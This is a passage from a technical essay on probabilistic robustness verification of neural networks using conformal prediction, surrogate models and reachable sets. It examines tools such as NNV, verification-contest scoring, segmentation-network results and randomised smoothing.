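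The mathematics is the same as in Vovk's paper and in the ⟨ε, ℓ, m⟩ guarantee, so the contribution is mainly a clear recipe with software. The recipe cannot make up for too few inputs. With the 19 inputs of the two-output example, even the highest score gives only 86% confidence in 90% coverage, and reaching 95% confidence would take at least 29 inputs. If each of many regions has its own bound, 95% confidence in each bound does not guarantee 95% confidence that all of them hold.

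### The link with scenario optimisation

Control engineers know the same binomial sum from scenario optimisation, a method for finding the best decision that satisfies a constraint for nearly every value of an uncertain quantity. They sample m values, sometimes discard k of them, and find the best decision that satisfies the constraint for the rest. The theory then gives an upper bound on the probability that a new value violates the constraint.

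Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, showed that split conformal prediction reduces to a problem of this type. The only variable is the bound, which the problem minimizes. Each calibration input adds the constraint that its score may not exceed the bound. Once the k = m − ℓ highest scores are discarded, the smallest bound that satisfies the remaining constraints is R_ℓ, and scenario theory gives the binomial sum above. O'Sullivan and colleagues later worked out the connection in both directions and showed that the scenario formula, which is only an upper limit in general, is exact in this case.

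The link is useful because scenario theory also covers decisions made up of several numbers. Suppose the half-widths for "cat" and "dog" are each output's largest error in the calibration set. The ordinary rank argument does not cover this choice, but scenario theory does, as a decision with two variables. For 99% coverage with 95% confidence, it requires 473 inputs instead of 299, the same number as using the second-largest score. With 19 inputs, the average failure rate is at most 2/20, which agrees with the 10% worked out earlier for this shortcut. Every output adds a variable, so a network with eight million outputs needs far fewer inputs if the scales are set on separate data.

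One can also calibrate each output separately and combine the resulting bounds. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) does this by applying a union bound twice. The failure probabilities and the shortfalls in confidence both add, so two bounds that each have 99% coverage with 95% confidence together have 98% coverage with 90% confidence.

### Why the rank must come before the scores

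Lin and Bansal applied their result to DeepReach, a tool that trains a neural network to tell safe states of a system from unsafe ones. In a problem with three vehicles that must not collide, they sampled 3,684,118 states from a region the network had classified as safe, and 731 turned out to be unsafe in simulation. They concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region is safe. At a much higher confidence, tolerating some violations let them certify a safe volume of 0.81 instead of 0.56, while the guaranteed level of safety fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

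However, the number 731 came from the data, and the conformal guarantee requires a rank chosen before anyone sees the scores. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, give a two-sample example of the problem. An unsafe state scores 1, a safe state scores 0, and the lower of the two scores is the bound. Suppose 60% of states are unsafe. The bound is 1 if both samples are unsafe, which happens 36% of the time, and it then covers every state. Otherwise the bound is 0 and covers only the 40% of states that are safe. The theorem guarantees at least 50% coverage with at least 25% confidence, and this holds because 36% of calibration sets reach 100% coverage. But it is always wrong in this example to infer from a bound of 0 that at least half of all states are safe, because only 40% are.

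Coppola and Mazo recommend a confidence interval for a proportion, such as the one Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. To compute it, one fixes the set, then counts the violations in a fresh sample and solves the binomial sum for ε. Lin and Bansal's formula equals the upper limit of this interval, so their figure holds for a region fixed before sampling, even though conformal prediction is the wrong justification for it.

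This alternative is useful for surrogates too. In the earlier proof, the surrogate's "cat" score is at least 4 and its "dog" score is at most 2, so with scales of 0.10 and 0.40, "cat" still wins on any input whose nonconformity score is below 4. An engineer can set the threshold at 4 and count how many fresh inputs reach it. If none of 299 do, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of inputs stay below it. Conformal prediction is more useful when no such threshold is known in advance and the engineer wants to know how large the errors are.

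Setting the conformal rank from the observed number of violations breaks the coverage guarantee, but a union bound over every possible number of violations restores it. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) reports how much this correction loosens the upper limit on the failure rate. The tests used estimated reachable sets for a Duffing oscillator, a standard example of a chaotic system, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. With 1,500 samples, the limit was 2.26% from counting violations of a fixed set and 2.80% from the corrected conformal method. With 15,000 samples, the limits were 0.73% and 0.84%.

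Dietrich and colleagues also compared conformal prediction with scenario optimisation, using each to shrink an ellipsoid that was larger than necessary. With 72,347 samples, the two methods gave nearly identical sets. With 1,047 samples, conformal prediction reduced the ellipsoid's volume by 3.2 and scenario optimisation reduced it by 0.2. They conclude that scenario optimisation needs fewer samples for guarantees of this kind.

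That conclusion seems to reflect how the paper chose the rank more than the methods themselves. The paper chose the conformal sample size so that coverage would stay within five percentage points of 95%, which guarantees only 90%, while the scenario set had to reach 95% at the same confidence. If the paper had taken the conformal rank from the binomial sum, both methods would have kept the same scores and produced the same set. Scenario optimisation also discarded only six samples, based on a simplified formula, although the exact sum allows 15.

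### Coverage at a particular input

The 90% is an average over all inputs, so some inputs can have a much lower chance of being inside the bound. Failures are concentrated where the surrogate is worst. In the two-output example, suppose an input has a higher score than 99% of inputs. The bound covers it only if at least two of the 19 calibration inputs have higher scores, which has a probability of about 1.5%. For an input with a median score, the probability of being covered is above 99.99%. Once the engineer has computed the bound, whether the error at a given input x is inside it is already determined, because f and g are fixed functions.

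Vovk saw a similar imbalance in a spam filter with a 5% error target. Averaged over eight runs, the error rate was 2.9% for messages with many dollar signs and 6.7% for those with few. When the same messages were divided by type, it was 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam. Calibrating genuine email and spam separately brought the error rate for each to about 5%, but these rates are still averages within each group.

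The guarantee cannot usefully be extended to each single input. Vovk proved, building on a result by Lei and Wasserman, that a method with coverage of at least 1 − ε at almost every input, for every possible data distribution, must usually return infinitely long intervals. The only exceptions are inputs with a positive probability of being drawn exactly, and there are none when pixel values vary continuously. The proof works because the outputs could be changed to anything in a region so small that the calibration inputs almost certainly miss it. The calibration data would stay the same, so the method would return the same interval, but that interval would have to cover the changed outputs too. A finite bound for every input therefore requires knowledge of the network beyond its sampled outputs, such as its weights, which deterministic verifiers use.

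## Adding the error bound to a proof about the surrogate

Calibration produces a box that contains the approximation error q(x) for most random inputs. A verifier produces a set that contains the surrogate's output g(x) for every input in the input set. The large network's output is f(x) = g(x) + q(x), so adding the box to the set gives a larger set that contains f(x) for most random inputs. This result is easy to misread because software can report it in the same words as an ordinary proof.

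### The combination theorem

The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other:

G ⊕ Q = { a + b : a ∈ G and b ∈ Q }.

The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends, so [2.0, 2.6] ⊕ [−0.125, 0.125] = [1.875, 2.725]. For two boxes, the same rule applies to each output.

Let W be a sampling distribution that draws inputs only from the input set I. Suppose that

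g(x) ∈ G for every x in I, and

Pr[ q(x) ∈ Q ] ≥ 1 − ε, when x is a random draw from W.

Then

Pr[ f(x) ∈ G ⊕ Q ] ≥ 1 − ε, when x is a random draw from W.

The proof starts with a point x drawn from W. Since x is in I, g(x) is certainly in G. Whenever q(x) is also in Q, f(x) is the sum of a point in G and a point in Q, so it lies in G ⊕ Q. Since q(x) is in Q with probability at least 1 − ε, f(x) is in G ⊕ Q with at least that probability.

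The condition on g is proved for all inputs, while the condition on q is a statistical statement about a random input. The conclusion is also statistical and has the same coverage as the error bound, because g(x) is always in G and adds no chance of failure. If G also came from sampling and could fail to contain g(x) with probability ε′, the union bound would reduce the coverage to 1 − ε − ε′. Both g(x) and q(x) depend on x, but the proof doesn't require them to be independent.

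The box Q depends on the calibration set and reaches its target coverage with confidence 1 − β. Whenever it does, the theorem applies and G ⊕ Q reaches the target too, so the same confidence holds for G ⊕ Q.

An engineer can therefore keep improving G after calibration. If the first reachable set is too loose, the verifier can split the input set into pieces and compute a tighter one, as often as time allows. This doesn't reduce coverage or confidence, because the theorem holds for any set that contains all the surrogate's outputs. But changing the surrogate itself changes the errors, so it requires a new calibration.

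The theorem also covers the case with no surrogate, where g = 0 and G ⊕ Q is Q. According to VeriVITAL, NNV falls back on this simpler method when the perturbation has very many dimensions. The result then depends entirely on sampling, with no proof about a surrogate.

### Three verdicts in the two-output example

VeriVITAL defines three verdicts for each pixel of a segmented image, and the same definitions work for a classifier's single label:

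- **Robust:** the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.
- **Non-robust:** a different class wins throughout the set.
- **Unknown:** the score ranges overlap, so the set does not settle which class wins.

Suppose the lead in the two-output example is narrower than before, and the verifier proves that the surrogate's "cat" score lies in [2.0, 2.6] and its "dog" score in [0.9, 1.3] over the whole input set. Calibration with separate scales gave half-widths of 0.125 and 0.50. The table shows the verdict for this pair of half-widths and two others.

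| Half-widths ("cat", "dog") | Lowest "cat" score | Highest "dog" score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 and 0.50 | 1.875 | 1.80 | Robust |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.80 | Unknown |
| 0.14 and 0.56 | 1.86 | 1.86 | Unknown |

A common half-width of 0.50 makes the "cat" bound four times as wide, so the verdict can no longer be proved. Leaving the errors unscaled gave a slightly smaller common half-width of 0.46, but this also fails, giving 1.54 against 1.76.

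The last row uses the highest calibration score instead of the second-highest. That raises the confidence in 90% coverage from 58% to 86%, but it produces an exact tie, so the engineer has to choose between the verdict and the extra confidence. More calibration inputs, a tighter reachable set for the surrogate, or a better surrogate might provide both.

All three rows come down to one comparison. The lowest value of the "cat" score minus the "dog" score anywhere in G ⊕ Q is

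(lowest value of g_cat − g_dog in G) − (σ_cat + σ_dog),

when the centres are zero. The surrogate's lead has to exceed the sum of the two half-widths. Here the lead is 2.0 − 1.3 = 0.7, and the half-widths add up to 0.625, 1.0 and 0.70.

The lead of 0.7 assumes that the surrogate's lowest "cat" score and highest "dog" score can occur together, which is often false. Suppose "dog" rises in a straight line from 0.9 to 1.3 as "cat" rises from 2.0 to 2.6. The ranges are the same, but the lead never drops below 1.1, so "cat" stays ahead by at least 0.1 even with the common half-width of 0.50. A verifier that stores only a range for each output could not establish this larger lead. Whether the proof succeeds can therefore depend as much on the shape of G as on the size of Q.

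The Minkowski sum has a similar weakness. It pairs every surrogate output with every error in the box, although some errors may occur only with certain outputs. This makes the set larger than necessary, and the coverage of f(x) is often higher than the coverage of q(x). In the example, the calibration input with the highest score had a "dog" error of 0.56, which is outside the box. If the surrogate's "dog" score on that input is 1.0, the large network's score is 1.56, which is still below the limit of 1.80.

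### How to read a probabilistic verdict

A deterministic verifier that returns "robust" has shown that f(x) has the right label for every x in the input set. The combination theorem shows only that a random x from W has the right label with probability at least 1 − ε. It does not prove that the reachable set of f lies inside G ⊕ Q.

In the earlier example, the "dog" score of f jumps by 50 in a corner of the input set that W almost never samples. The score there is above 50, but the largest "dog" score in G ⊕ Q is 1.80. A verdict of "robust" with 99.9% coverage would still be valid, even though some images in the input set get the wrong label.

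There can also be an enormous number of exceptions, and an attacker needs only one. The number of small colour pictures counted earlier has 1,466 digits. If W draws them all with equal probability and one in a thousand is an exception, the number of exceptions has 1,463 digits.

The 99.9% is also not the probability that the network is robust. For a fixed network and input set, either some input gets the wrong label or none does, and the theorem doesn't give a probability for either case.

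The "non-robust" verdict is easier to confirm. If nearly every random input gets the wrong label, running f on a few random inputs will almost certainly produce a counterexample, which disproves robustness without any statistics. A single misclassified input also disproves robustness when the verdict would otherwise be "unknown". Checking the calibration inputs for violations therefore makes sense, since f has to run on all of them anyway.

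A surrogate probably offers little advantage for checking a single property chosen in advance. An engineer could run f on 6,905 random inputs and, if none violated the property, conclude with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs satisfy it, without a surrogate, verifier or error bound. The set G ⊕ Q is more general, because every property that holds throughout the set is true of f(x) whenever f(x) lies in it. The engineer can therefore check a thousand properties on the set, including ones nobody had thought of before calibration, and those that hold throughout it will all hold together on a random input with probability at least 1 − ε.

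### The probabilistic mode of NNV3

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV, a MATLAB tool that represents reachable sets as star sets. Each point in a star set is an anchor point plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, where the weights must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Unlike boxes, star sets can describe outputs that rise and fall together.

Adding an error box to a star set gives another star set. The anchor moves by the centre of the box, and each output adds one new direction, with length σ_k and a weight between −1 and 1. The resulting set can be checked with the same routine as a deterministic reachable set. Tumlin and colleagues note that the memory it needs grows with the number of outputs. Each output constraint also requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints.

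The basic inputs are a network, an input set and an unsafe region of outputs. In the short deterministic example in the documentation for VeriVITAL's *NNV*, the network has three inputs that each range from 0.4 to 0.6, and an output is unsafe if its first entry is zero or less. The checking routine returns 1 for safe, 0 for unsafe and 2 for unknown. The probabilistic mode also needs a sampling distribution, and a calibration size and rank that give the desired coverage and confidence. Both modes use the same checking routine, so anyone reporting a "safe" result should say which mode produced it and, for the probabilistic mode, give the distribution, coverage and confidence.

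Tumlin and colleagues tested the mode on TinyYOLO, an object-detection network, using three properties picked at random from the network's 72-property benchmark in the 2023 verification contest. Each property allows changes of up to 1/255 in the input. The tool first searched at random for counterexamples, then trained a surrogate and calibrated its error, with coverage and confidence both set to 99.9%. All three properties passed, each taking between 111 and 132 seconds on a workstation with a powerful graphics card.

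Each property required 9,230 calibration inputs. That is the smallest number for which the second-largest score gives this coverage and confidence, so the tool presumably discards the largest score, as in VeriVITAL's examples. Using the largest score would have required 6,905 inputs. VeriVITAL notes that every new input set needs its own calibration, which is the main computational burden.

Tumlin and colleagues tested only three of the 72 properties, and they call the test a feasibility demonstration. Testing all 72 at the same speed would have taken under two and a half hours. The guarantees would also have been weaker as a group, because with 99.9% confidence in each of 72 bounds, the probability that at least one fails could be as high as 7.2%.

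The network also seems a poor example of one that only a probabilistic method can handle. Tumlin and colleagues recommend the mode for networks too large for deterministic analysis to finish. TinyYOLO may be too large for NNV's own deterministic methods, but Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties in the 2026 contest. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 72. The three positive verdicts are therefore unsurprising, and they are better evidence that the software runs at this scale than of what it adds.

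### Probabilistic answers in the verification contest

The annual contest is the main public record of NNV's answers alongside those of other tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. A tool gains 10 points for correctly answering that a property holds or fails, gets none for "unknown", and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. The organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand, so they accept "holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

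The same scoring applies to every method, so a "holds" from NNV's conformal method earns the same 10 points as a proof. A tool gains points on average by answering "holds" as long as other tools refute fewer than one in sixteen of those answers. The 2025 and 2026 results give one count of verified properties per tool and do not separate probabilistic answers from deterministic ones.

The lack of separation matters most for a 2025 benchmark of 200 properties of CIFAR-100 image classifiers. Kaulen and colleagues scored the contest twice because rounding sometimes made a counterexample that worked on one computer fail on another. The first scoring required an exact violation, and the second allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

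| Tool and scoring | "Holds" accepted | "Fails" accepted | Marked incorrect | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV, exact | 190 | 0 | 0 | 1,900 |
| NNV, with tolerance | 171 | 0 | 19 | −1,140 |
| α,β-CROWN, either | 100 | 29 | 0 | 1,290 |

NNV won the benchmark by a wide margin under the exact scoring. With the tolerance, it came last and fell from fifth to sixth in the contest overall.

The exact results also contradict each other. NNV received credit for 190 properties that hold and α,β-CROWN for 29 that fail, but there were only 200 properties, so at least 19 must count as both holding and failing. Ladner and colleagues acknowledged the following year that, under earlier tolerance rules, two contradictory answers could, in principle, both be accepted.

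NNV's 19 answers may not all have been wrong, because a counterexample that passes only with the tolerance might use an input slightly outside the input set or produce an output just short of a violation. Still, NNV answered "holds" on at least 19 of the 29 properties for which α,β-CROWN had a counterexample. A method that samples at random would probably do this if the counterexamples occupy a tiny part of the input set, where a directed search can find them but random sampling almost never does.

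These answers were probably conformal, although the evidence is indirect. NNV's deterministic methods were well behind the leaders on much smaller networks. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, for instance, NNV verified 71 properties and α,β-CROWN verified 139. The same methods are unlikely to have proved nearly twice as many properties as α,β-CROWN on networks with millions of parameters. The only other benchmark on which NNV alone came first was the object detector, where it received credit for 71 of 72 properties and α,β-CROWN for 61. However, VeriVITAL's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* lists no conformal step in NNV's contest strategy, which it describes as a search over 100 random samples followed by deterministic reachability analysis, with several linear-program solvers to fall back on.

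If the answers were conformal, the 19 penalties would not show that the coverage guarantee had failed, because the contest question is whether the property holds for every input. For the same reason, an answer that nobody refutes earns full points but provides little evidence about whether the stated coverage was correct. To check the coverage, the organisers would have to draw fresh inputs from W and count how many outputs fall outside the set.

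Like NNV, SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, can answer "holds" without a proof. It evaluates a network at well-spread sample points, searches from those points for the most extreme outputs, and answers "holds" if it finds none that are unsafe. Das describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On a 2025 benchmark of sentence classifiers, SobolBox answered "holds" 816 times. Kaulen and colleagues marked 21 of those answers incorrect under the exact scoring and 403 with the tolerance. SobolBox's answers have no coverage guarantee, unlike those from the conformal method, but both kinds of answer appear in the same column as proofs.

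In 2026, the organisers tightened the rules so that a counterexample counts against other tools only if it violates the original specification, with no tolerance, when the organisers run the network. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool is penalised. Under these rules, Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect answers for NNV or its successor n2v. NNV verified 93 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. It also verified 80 properties on a similar benchmark of larger images, up from none in 2025. The organisers left NNV out of the object detector's results, as they do when a tool times out on every property.

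This clean record gives some reassurance about NNV as a whole, but little about its conformal mode. The published totals don't show how many answers came from that mode, and the new rules protect a tool from counterexamples very close to the boundary.

The organisers also recorded incorrect results for deterministic tools, including 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include claimed counterexamples that failed the check. Bugs of this kind matter for conformal verification too, because if the surrogate's reachable set is wrong, G ⊕ Q is wrong however carefully one calibrates the error.

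The organisers eventually want to require any tool that answers "holds" to supply a proof that other software can check. This rule would separate the two kinds of answer, because a conformal tool could supply a proof about the surrogate, along with its calibration inputs and the errors on them, but not a proof about the large network.

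## Segmentation networks with very many outputs

Semantic segmentation networks have far more outputs than classifiers because they compute a score for every class at every pixel. CamVid, a standard collection of street scenes, has 12 classes and images of 720 × 960 pixels, which gives the 8,294,400 outputs mentioned earlier.

Deterministic verifiers have handled much smaller segmentation networks. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2021), by Tran, Pal and colleagues, showed how to compute reachable sets for up-sampling layers, which enlarge a network's coarse internal grid back to the size of the image. Their tests used M2NIST, a dataset of small images with several handwritten digits in each. A network for M2NIST has 59,136 outputs, less than a hundredth of the number for CamVid.

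The usual summary of a segmentation result is the robustness value, the percentage of pixels with the verdict "robust":

RV = 100 × N_robust / N_pixels.

A conformal bound covers all outputs jointly, so 99.9% coverage means that for at least 999 in 1,000 random inputs, every robust pixel keeps its original label.

### Why a box around the outputs becomes loose

Without a surrogate, the conformal box has to cover the outputs themselves, and when there are millions of outputs, it tends to be much larger than necessary.

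Part of the problem is that a box ignores how the scores move together. Suppose that darkening a street scene moves one pixel's "road" score between 3 and 5, and that its "pavement" score is always exactly 1 lower, so "road" always wins. A box that covers both ranges also includes a "road" score of 3 with a "pavement" score of 4, where "pavement" would win. When millions of scores move together, nearly all of the box consists of combinations that never occur.

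Having more outputs also makes the box wider, because the nonconformity score is the maximum over all outputs and each one is another chance for a large score. If the outputs were independent and normally distributed, a 99.9% interval for a single output would extend 3.3 standard deviations on either side of its average. To cover all 8,294,400 outputs together with the same probability, each interval would have to extend 6.4 standard deviations. Real outputs are far from independent, which makes the effect smaller.

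A good surrogate helps with both problems, because the box then has to cover only the approximation error.

### Compressing the outputs

A surrogate with eight million outputs is hard to train directly. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Navid Hashemi et al., NeurIPS 2025) therefore compresses the outputs first. VeriVITAL documents the steps.

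The method describes each perturbed image as the original image x plus a weighted sum of r fixed noise images:

x_adv = x + λ_1 x_1^noise + … + λ_r x_r^noise.

Each weight λ_i can vary within a given range. For instance, if each noise image darkens one colour channel of one pixel, each weight controls how dark that channel becomes. Since the weights determine the perturbed image, the surrogate can take the r weights as its input instead of the image.

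On the output side, a few directions often account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds them. The textbook version uses a table of how each pair of outputs varies together, which for CamVid would have 69 trillion entries. A technique called deflation avoids this table by finding one direction at a time:

1. Draw t random weight vectors, run f on the resulting images, and store the outputs as vectors z_1, …, z_t.
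2. Find the unit vector a that maximises (1/t) Σ (a · z_j)², the average squared length of the outputs along a.
3. Remove this direction from the data by replacing each z_j with z_j − (a · z_j)a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N directions, where N is much smaller than the number of outputs.

Suppose a network with two outputs has the four training outputs (3, 4), (−3, −4), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the outputs' components along it are 5, −5, 0 and 0. Subtracting these components reduces the first two outputs to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the next direction is (0.8, −0.6). Keeping only the first direction would describe each output with one number instead of two, with an error of length at most 1.

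Step 2 uses gradient ascent to optimise over one variable per output. Hashemi and colleagues argue that the search converges to the right answer because the problem has saddle points but no local maxima that aren't global. An inaccurate direction wouldn't invalidate the guarantee, because the approximation error includes whatever the N directions miss.

The N directions form the columns of a matrix A. Multiplying an output y by the transpose of A gives N reduced coordinates, v = Aᵀy, and multiplying v by A gives an approximation of y with the same number of entries.

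### A small network for the reduced outputs

A small ReLU network g₂ then learns to predict the N reduced coordinates from the r weights. The complete surrogate is

g(x_adv) = A g₂(λ).

NNV computes a star set that contains g₂(λ) for every allowed λ. According to *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), star sets can give exact or approximate reachable sets for ReLU networks. Multiplying the star set's anchor and directions by A produces a star set for g, with the same inequalities on the weights. NNV therefore analyses only a small network with N outputs, and the millions of outputs first appear in this multiplication.

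Inflating the surrogate's star set by the conformal error box then gives a reachable set for f. The box contains every vector z with

|z_k − c_k| ≤ σ_k for every output k.

*PCA-DDReach* (2025) describes a similar method for physical systems whose motion is partly random. A ReLU network learns to predict simulated trajectories from their starting states, and a conformal hypercube, also written as a star set, covers the prediction errors. VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary* lists linear and ReLU surrogates as the options for NNV's version of the method.

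The design has trouble when r is large. One CamVid test varies three colour channels in about 41,472 pixels, so g₂ would need 124,416 inputs. NNV ran out of time or memory on surrogates like this.

More memory might not make the method useful, because even a perfect surrogate can have a reachable set far wider than the range of outputs on random inputs. Suppose one output is the sum of 124,416 weights, each between −1 and 1, and g reproduces it exactly. The reachable set runs from −124,416 to 124,416, which is correct because an attacker who controls the weights can reach either end. If the weights are instead independent and uniformly distributed, they largely cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of only about 204. The most extreme of 4,000 random inputs would typically give a sum about 750 away from zero. The reachable set is therefore more than 150 times as wide as the range of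 the sampled outputs, so many pixels could end up "unknown".

### The clipping block

In their follow-up paper, Hashemi and colleagues replace the trained network with what they call a clipping block, the surrogate mentioned earlier. It moves each output of f that lies outside the convex hull of the training outputs to the nearest point in the hull and leaves other outputs unchanged.

For a network with one output, the hull is an interval. If the training outputs range from 1.0 to 3.0, the block leaves 2.4 unchanged and moves 3.2 to 3.0, with an error of 0.2. If calibration gives a centre of 0 and a half-width of 0.25, the final range is 0.75 to 3.25.

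For segmentation networks, the block works on the reduced coordinates. Writing CLP for the clipping step, the surrogate is

g(x) = A CLP(Aᵀ f(x)).

The surrogate g runs f and then clips its output, so it is no simpler than f. No verifier analyses g. Its reachable set follows from its construction, because clipping puts every result inside the hull whatever f computes. The combination theorem still applies, but the part about g is trivially true and gives no information about f. The clipping block shapes a region around sampled outputs, and calibration sets how far to enlarge it. As with the plain box, everything known about f comes from random inputs.

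This is also why the block can handle so many varying pixels. In the example with 124,416 weights, the hull would run from roughly −750 to 750, and calibration would widen it only a little. The region would have the promised coverage, but it would be much narrower than the true reachable set because it would leave out the outputs of extreme inputs, which random sampling almost never produces.

Finding the nearest point in the hull is an optimisation problem with one variable for each of the roughly 4,000 training outputs that Hashemi and colleagues use. They considered discarding outputs that are not corners of the hull, but in so many dimensions nearly all of them are probably corners. Euclidean distance leads to a quadratic program, which ran out of memory on retinal scans even on a machine with 540 GB. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate leads to a linear program,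 which ran stably.

They also prefer the linear program because it minimises the largest error in any logit, which is true when the block works on the logits directly. After compression, it instead minimises the largest error in the reduced coordinates, and the logit errors also depend on A and on what the N directions leave out.

The paper's printed formula for the error box is wrong. It adds to the centre a weighted average of the vectors σ_k e_k, where e_k is the unit vector for output k. With a centre of zero and half-widths of 0.125 and 0.50, as in the earlier "cat" and "dog" example, the formula gives only the line segment from (0.125, 0) to (0, 0.50), which contains no negative errors. The range that the paper later gives for each output does match the correct box:

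c_k + lb_k − σ_k ≤ f_k(x) ≤ c_k + ub_k + σ_k.

Here lb_k and ub_k are the lowest and highest values of output k among the training outputs, after compression.

As published, the pixel verdicts use only these separate ranges, so the hull can improve a verdict only by making the ranges narrower. The "road" and "pavement" pixel would still be "unknown", even if "pavement" were exactly 1 lower than "road" everywhere in the hull. Comparing the smallest lead anywhere in the hull with the sum of the half-widths would avoid this. It would also take little computation, because the smallest lead always occurs at one of the compressed training outputs.

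### Results on medical images and street scenes

Hashemi and colleagues tested the clipping block on three networks, with 200 test images for each. The table gives the average time per verification.

| Network | Images | Parameters | Outputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet1 | Chest X-rays (Lung Segmentation) | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 5.6 minutes |
| UNet2 | Retinal scans (OCTA-500) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 9.8 minutes |
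| BiSeNet | Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 18.3 minutes |

Each verification used 8,000 calibration inputs and the second-highest score, for 99.9% coverage with 99.7% confidence. Some tests perturbed the whole image, and others darkened randomly selected bright pixels, which made up 1% to 6% of the image in the three illustrated examples. The running time depended mainly on the speed of f and the number of calibration inputs, and hardly at all on how many pixels varied or by how much.

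α,β-CROWN and NNV's deterministic method both ran out of memory on all three networks, on the same machine, which had 512 GB of main memory and 48 GB of graphics memory. For input sets this large, the conformal method therefore gave an answer where two leading deterministic tools gave none, although its answer is a weaker kind of guarantee.

Each image needs its own calibration, so 200 CamVid images take about 61 hours for a single type and size of perturbation. On average, 0.6 of the 200 calibrations will miss the 99.9% coverage target. Any shortfall is likely to be slight, because the probability that any of the 200 has coverage below 99.8% is about 0.04%.

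To see how loose the bounds were, Hashemi and colleagues ran BiSeNet on a million fresh inputs for one CamVid image, with about 6% of its pixels darkened. About 3 in a million outputs fell outside the computed ranges, compared with a target of at most 1,000 in a million. They take even these few failures as a promising sign that the bounds are not too conservative.

The choice of rank explains only part of the gap between 3 and 1,000. With the second-highest of 8,000 scores, the expected failure rate is 2 in 8,001, or about 250 in a million. Fewer than one in a thousand calibration sets would give three failures or fewer. The rest probably comes from the Minkowski sum, which often gives f(x) higher coverage than q(x).

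They also report a bound ratio, which is the total width of the ranges observed in the million runs divided by the total width of the computed ranges. It was 0.53, so the computed ranges were nearly twice as wide as the observed ones. That is fairly tight for a joint bound on eight million outputs from 8,000 calibration inputs. But a million random inputs can miss the extremes of f, so the true ranges may be wider than the observed ones. The check covers only one image, and without a ratio for the plain box, it is hard to tell how much the hull helped.

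### Comparison with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is an older way to get guarantees for large segmentation networks. A 2026 presentation from ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse, describes it as the only existing approach for certifying pixel labels on large networks. The presentation proposes instead constraining a network so that its output can never change by more than its input does, and then bounding how far pixel accuracy can fall. It leaves out conformal prediction, perhaps because conformal prediction's guarantee does not cover every perturbation.

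Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, extended smoothing from classifiers to segmentation. Their method, SegCertify, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common label at each pixel. This procedure defines a new, smoothed network. If a pixel gets the same label with probability at least τ under the noise, its smoothed label stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

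r = σ Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The formula comes from a worst case. A perturbation of length d shifts all the noisy images by the same amount. The label loses the most probability when a flat boundary separates the images with that label from the rest, and the shift is perpendicular to the boundary, towards the other side. The label's probability then falls from τ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d = r. For σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, this gives r = 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.17.

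SegCertify abstains on a pixel when the noisy copies don't establish a probability above τ. It also corrects for testing many pixels, so that all the certified labels hold simultaneously at the chosen confidence. AdaptiveCertify, which Anani and colleagues published in 2024, abstains less often because it can fall back on a coarser class when a pixel's exact label is unstable.

Hashemi and colleagues made the comparison on HRNetV2, a network with 65.9 million parameters and about 2.5 million outputs, using street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They took the smoothing results from Anani and colleagues' paper and ran their own method on 200 images with the same radii. The table shows the percentage of pixels each method left uncertified, counting a conformal "unknown" as an abstention.

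| Noise σ | Threshold τ | Radius r | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 14% | 10% | 0.068% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 22% | 18% | 0.073% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

(The published table credits the SegCertify column to Fiacchini and Alamo, whose 2021 paper is about linear systems. The method is Fischer and colleagues'.)

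At the largest radius, the conformal method leaves about 100 of the 131,072 pixels in the output mask undecided, while SegCertify abstains on 39%. These figures are not directly comparable because the two methods give different guarantees. SegCertify's guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, but it applies to the smoothed network. The conformal method gives a guarantee about the original network that covers only most random perturbations from W. In this test, the coverage target was 99%, with 921 calibration inputs, so up to one random input in a hundred could change the label of a "robust" pixel.

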